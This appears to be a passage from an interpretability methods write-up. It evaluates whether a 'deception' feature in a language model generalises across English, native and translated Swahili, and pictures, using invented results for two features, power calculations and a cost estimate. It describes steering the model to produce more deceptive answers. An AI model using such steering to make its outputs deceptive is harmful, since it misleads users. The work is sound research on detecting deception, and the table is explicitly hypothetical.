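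*Sample size.* With 100 native Swahili scenarios, a feature must detect at least 70 to pass the sensitivity mark. A feature with a true detection rate of 80% will almost always pass, while one with a true rate of 70% will pass only about half the time. Rewording the same scenarios helps very little. Five versions of each of 200 scenarios make 1,000 texts, but if the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.8, those texts are worth only about 238 independent ones.

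In a steering test, the model answers 200 Swahili prompts twice, once with the feature turned up and once with a random feature at the same strength. Swahili speakers judge the answers without knowing which feature was used, and also record whether each answer is fluent and still in Swahili.

### Two features, line by line

In these invented results, all the percentages are shares of items on which the feature fires.

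| | Test | Items | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 20 examples about deception, in English, Swahili and pictures | 60 | 51 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| 2 | English: deception | 200 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | English: honest mistakes | 200 | 12% | 74% |
| 4 | English: fiction | 200 | 15% | 48% |
| 5 | Swahili translated from English: deception | 100 | 82% | 62% |
| 6 | Native Swahili: deception | 100 | 78% | 35% |
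| 7 | Swahili: honest mistakes | 200 | 11% | 31% |
| 8 | Swahili: fiction | 200 | 14% | 22% |
| 9 | Pictures: deception | 100 | 74% | 28% |
| 10 | Pictures: matched honest scenes | 100 | 13% | 24% |
| 11 | Swahili steering: extra deceptive answers compared with a random feature | 200 | +18 points | +2 points |

Feature B does better on lines 1 and 2. Nearly all of its strongest examples are about deception, both in the two languages and in pictures, and it detects slightly more English deception than Feature A does. A researcher who looked only at these two lines would choose the wrong feature.

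Feature B fires on 74% of honest mistakes (line 3), so it mostly responds to false statements, whether or not the speaker believes them. Its top examples looked right because most of the striking falsehoods in the corpus were lies. On equal numbers of lies and honest mistakes, 55% of Feature B's activations would be on lies, compared with 88% of Feature A's. Feature B also fires on about half of the stage scenes (line 4), which supports this reading.

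Lines 5 and 6 show that Feature B is unreliable in Swahili as well. It detects 62% of translated scenarios but only 35% of native ones, a 27-point difference with a margin of error of about 13 points. If Feature B fires on 90% of the English versions of the native scenarios, the native scenarios aren't simply subtler, and leftover traces of English in the translated ones probably help Feature B detect them. Feature A's 4-point difference is well within the margin of error.

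Feature B activates less in Swahili than in English, on both lies and honest mistakes, so the drop in its false alarms in lines 7 and 8 is not an improvement. Feature A's false alarms hardly change.

For pictures (lines 9 and 10), Feature B fires almost as often on honest scenes as on deceptive ones. Its impressive top pictures were only the few on which it fired most strongly. Feature A misses about a quarter of the deceptive scenes but separates the two groups clearly.

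Line 11 tests the feature's role. Feature A makes Swahili answers more deceptive, provided the judges also found them fluent and in Swahili. Feature B's 2 points could easily be due to chance.

Feature A passes, but it would be a poor deception detector on its own. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 Swahili texts contain deception. At 80% sensitivity, Feature A detects 800 of the 1,000 deceptive texts. The threshold sets a 5% false alarm rate, so the feature also fires on 4,950 of the 99,000 other texts, and only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

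### What the test costs

Most of the budget pays for human work. Including the selection data, the design needs 240 scenarios in three versions, or 720 original texts. Writing them costs about $2,200 at an assumed $3 per text. Translating them costs about $2,600, at 30 words per text and 12 cents a word. Karne paid native speakers $125 to $200 to check 200 pairs of sentences, and at that rate checking each translation twice costs around $1,200. Staging 280 photographs at $10 each adds $2,800, and judging the steered answers adds about $500. The total is a little over $9,000.

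Computing is a comparatively small part of the work. Chou and colleagues ran their experiments on a single data-centre graphics card in under 14 hours per language. Training an autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights would take more computing, but that baseline matters mainly for claims about whole dictionaries. For a single feature, comparing the lies with the honest mistakes serves much of the same purpose, because the two use nearly the same words.

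A researcher with $900 could still run the most useful part of the test. Swahili speakers would write 50 scenarios, each with a lie and an honest mistake, and a translator would put them into English. At the same rates, the writing, translation and checking would cost a little over $800. The researcher would need no selection data if they chose the feature by its label alone, and they could set the threshold using ordinary text, which is free. The margins of error would grow to 12 or 13 points, still small enough to distinguish 78% from 35%.

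The test can omit pictures if the claim is only about languages, and it can omit steering if the claim is only about when the feature fires. It should keep the examples of honest mistakes and the native Swahili examples, because without them Feature B looks like the better feature in English and only moderately worse in Swahili.
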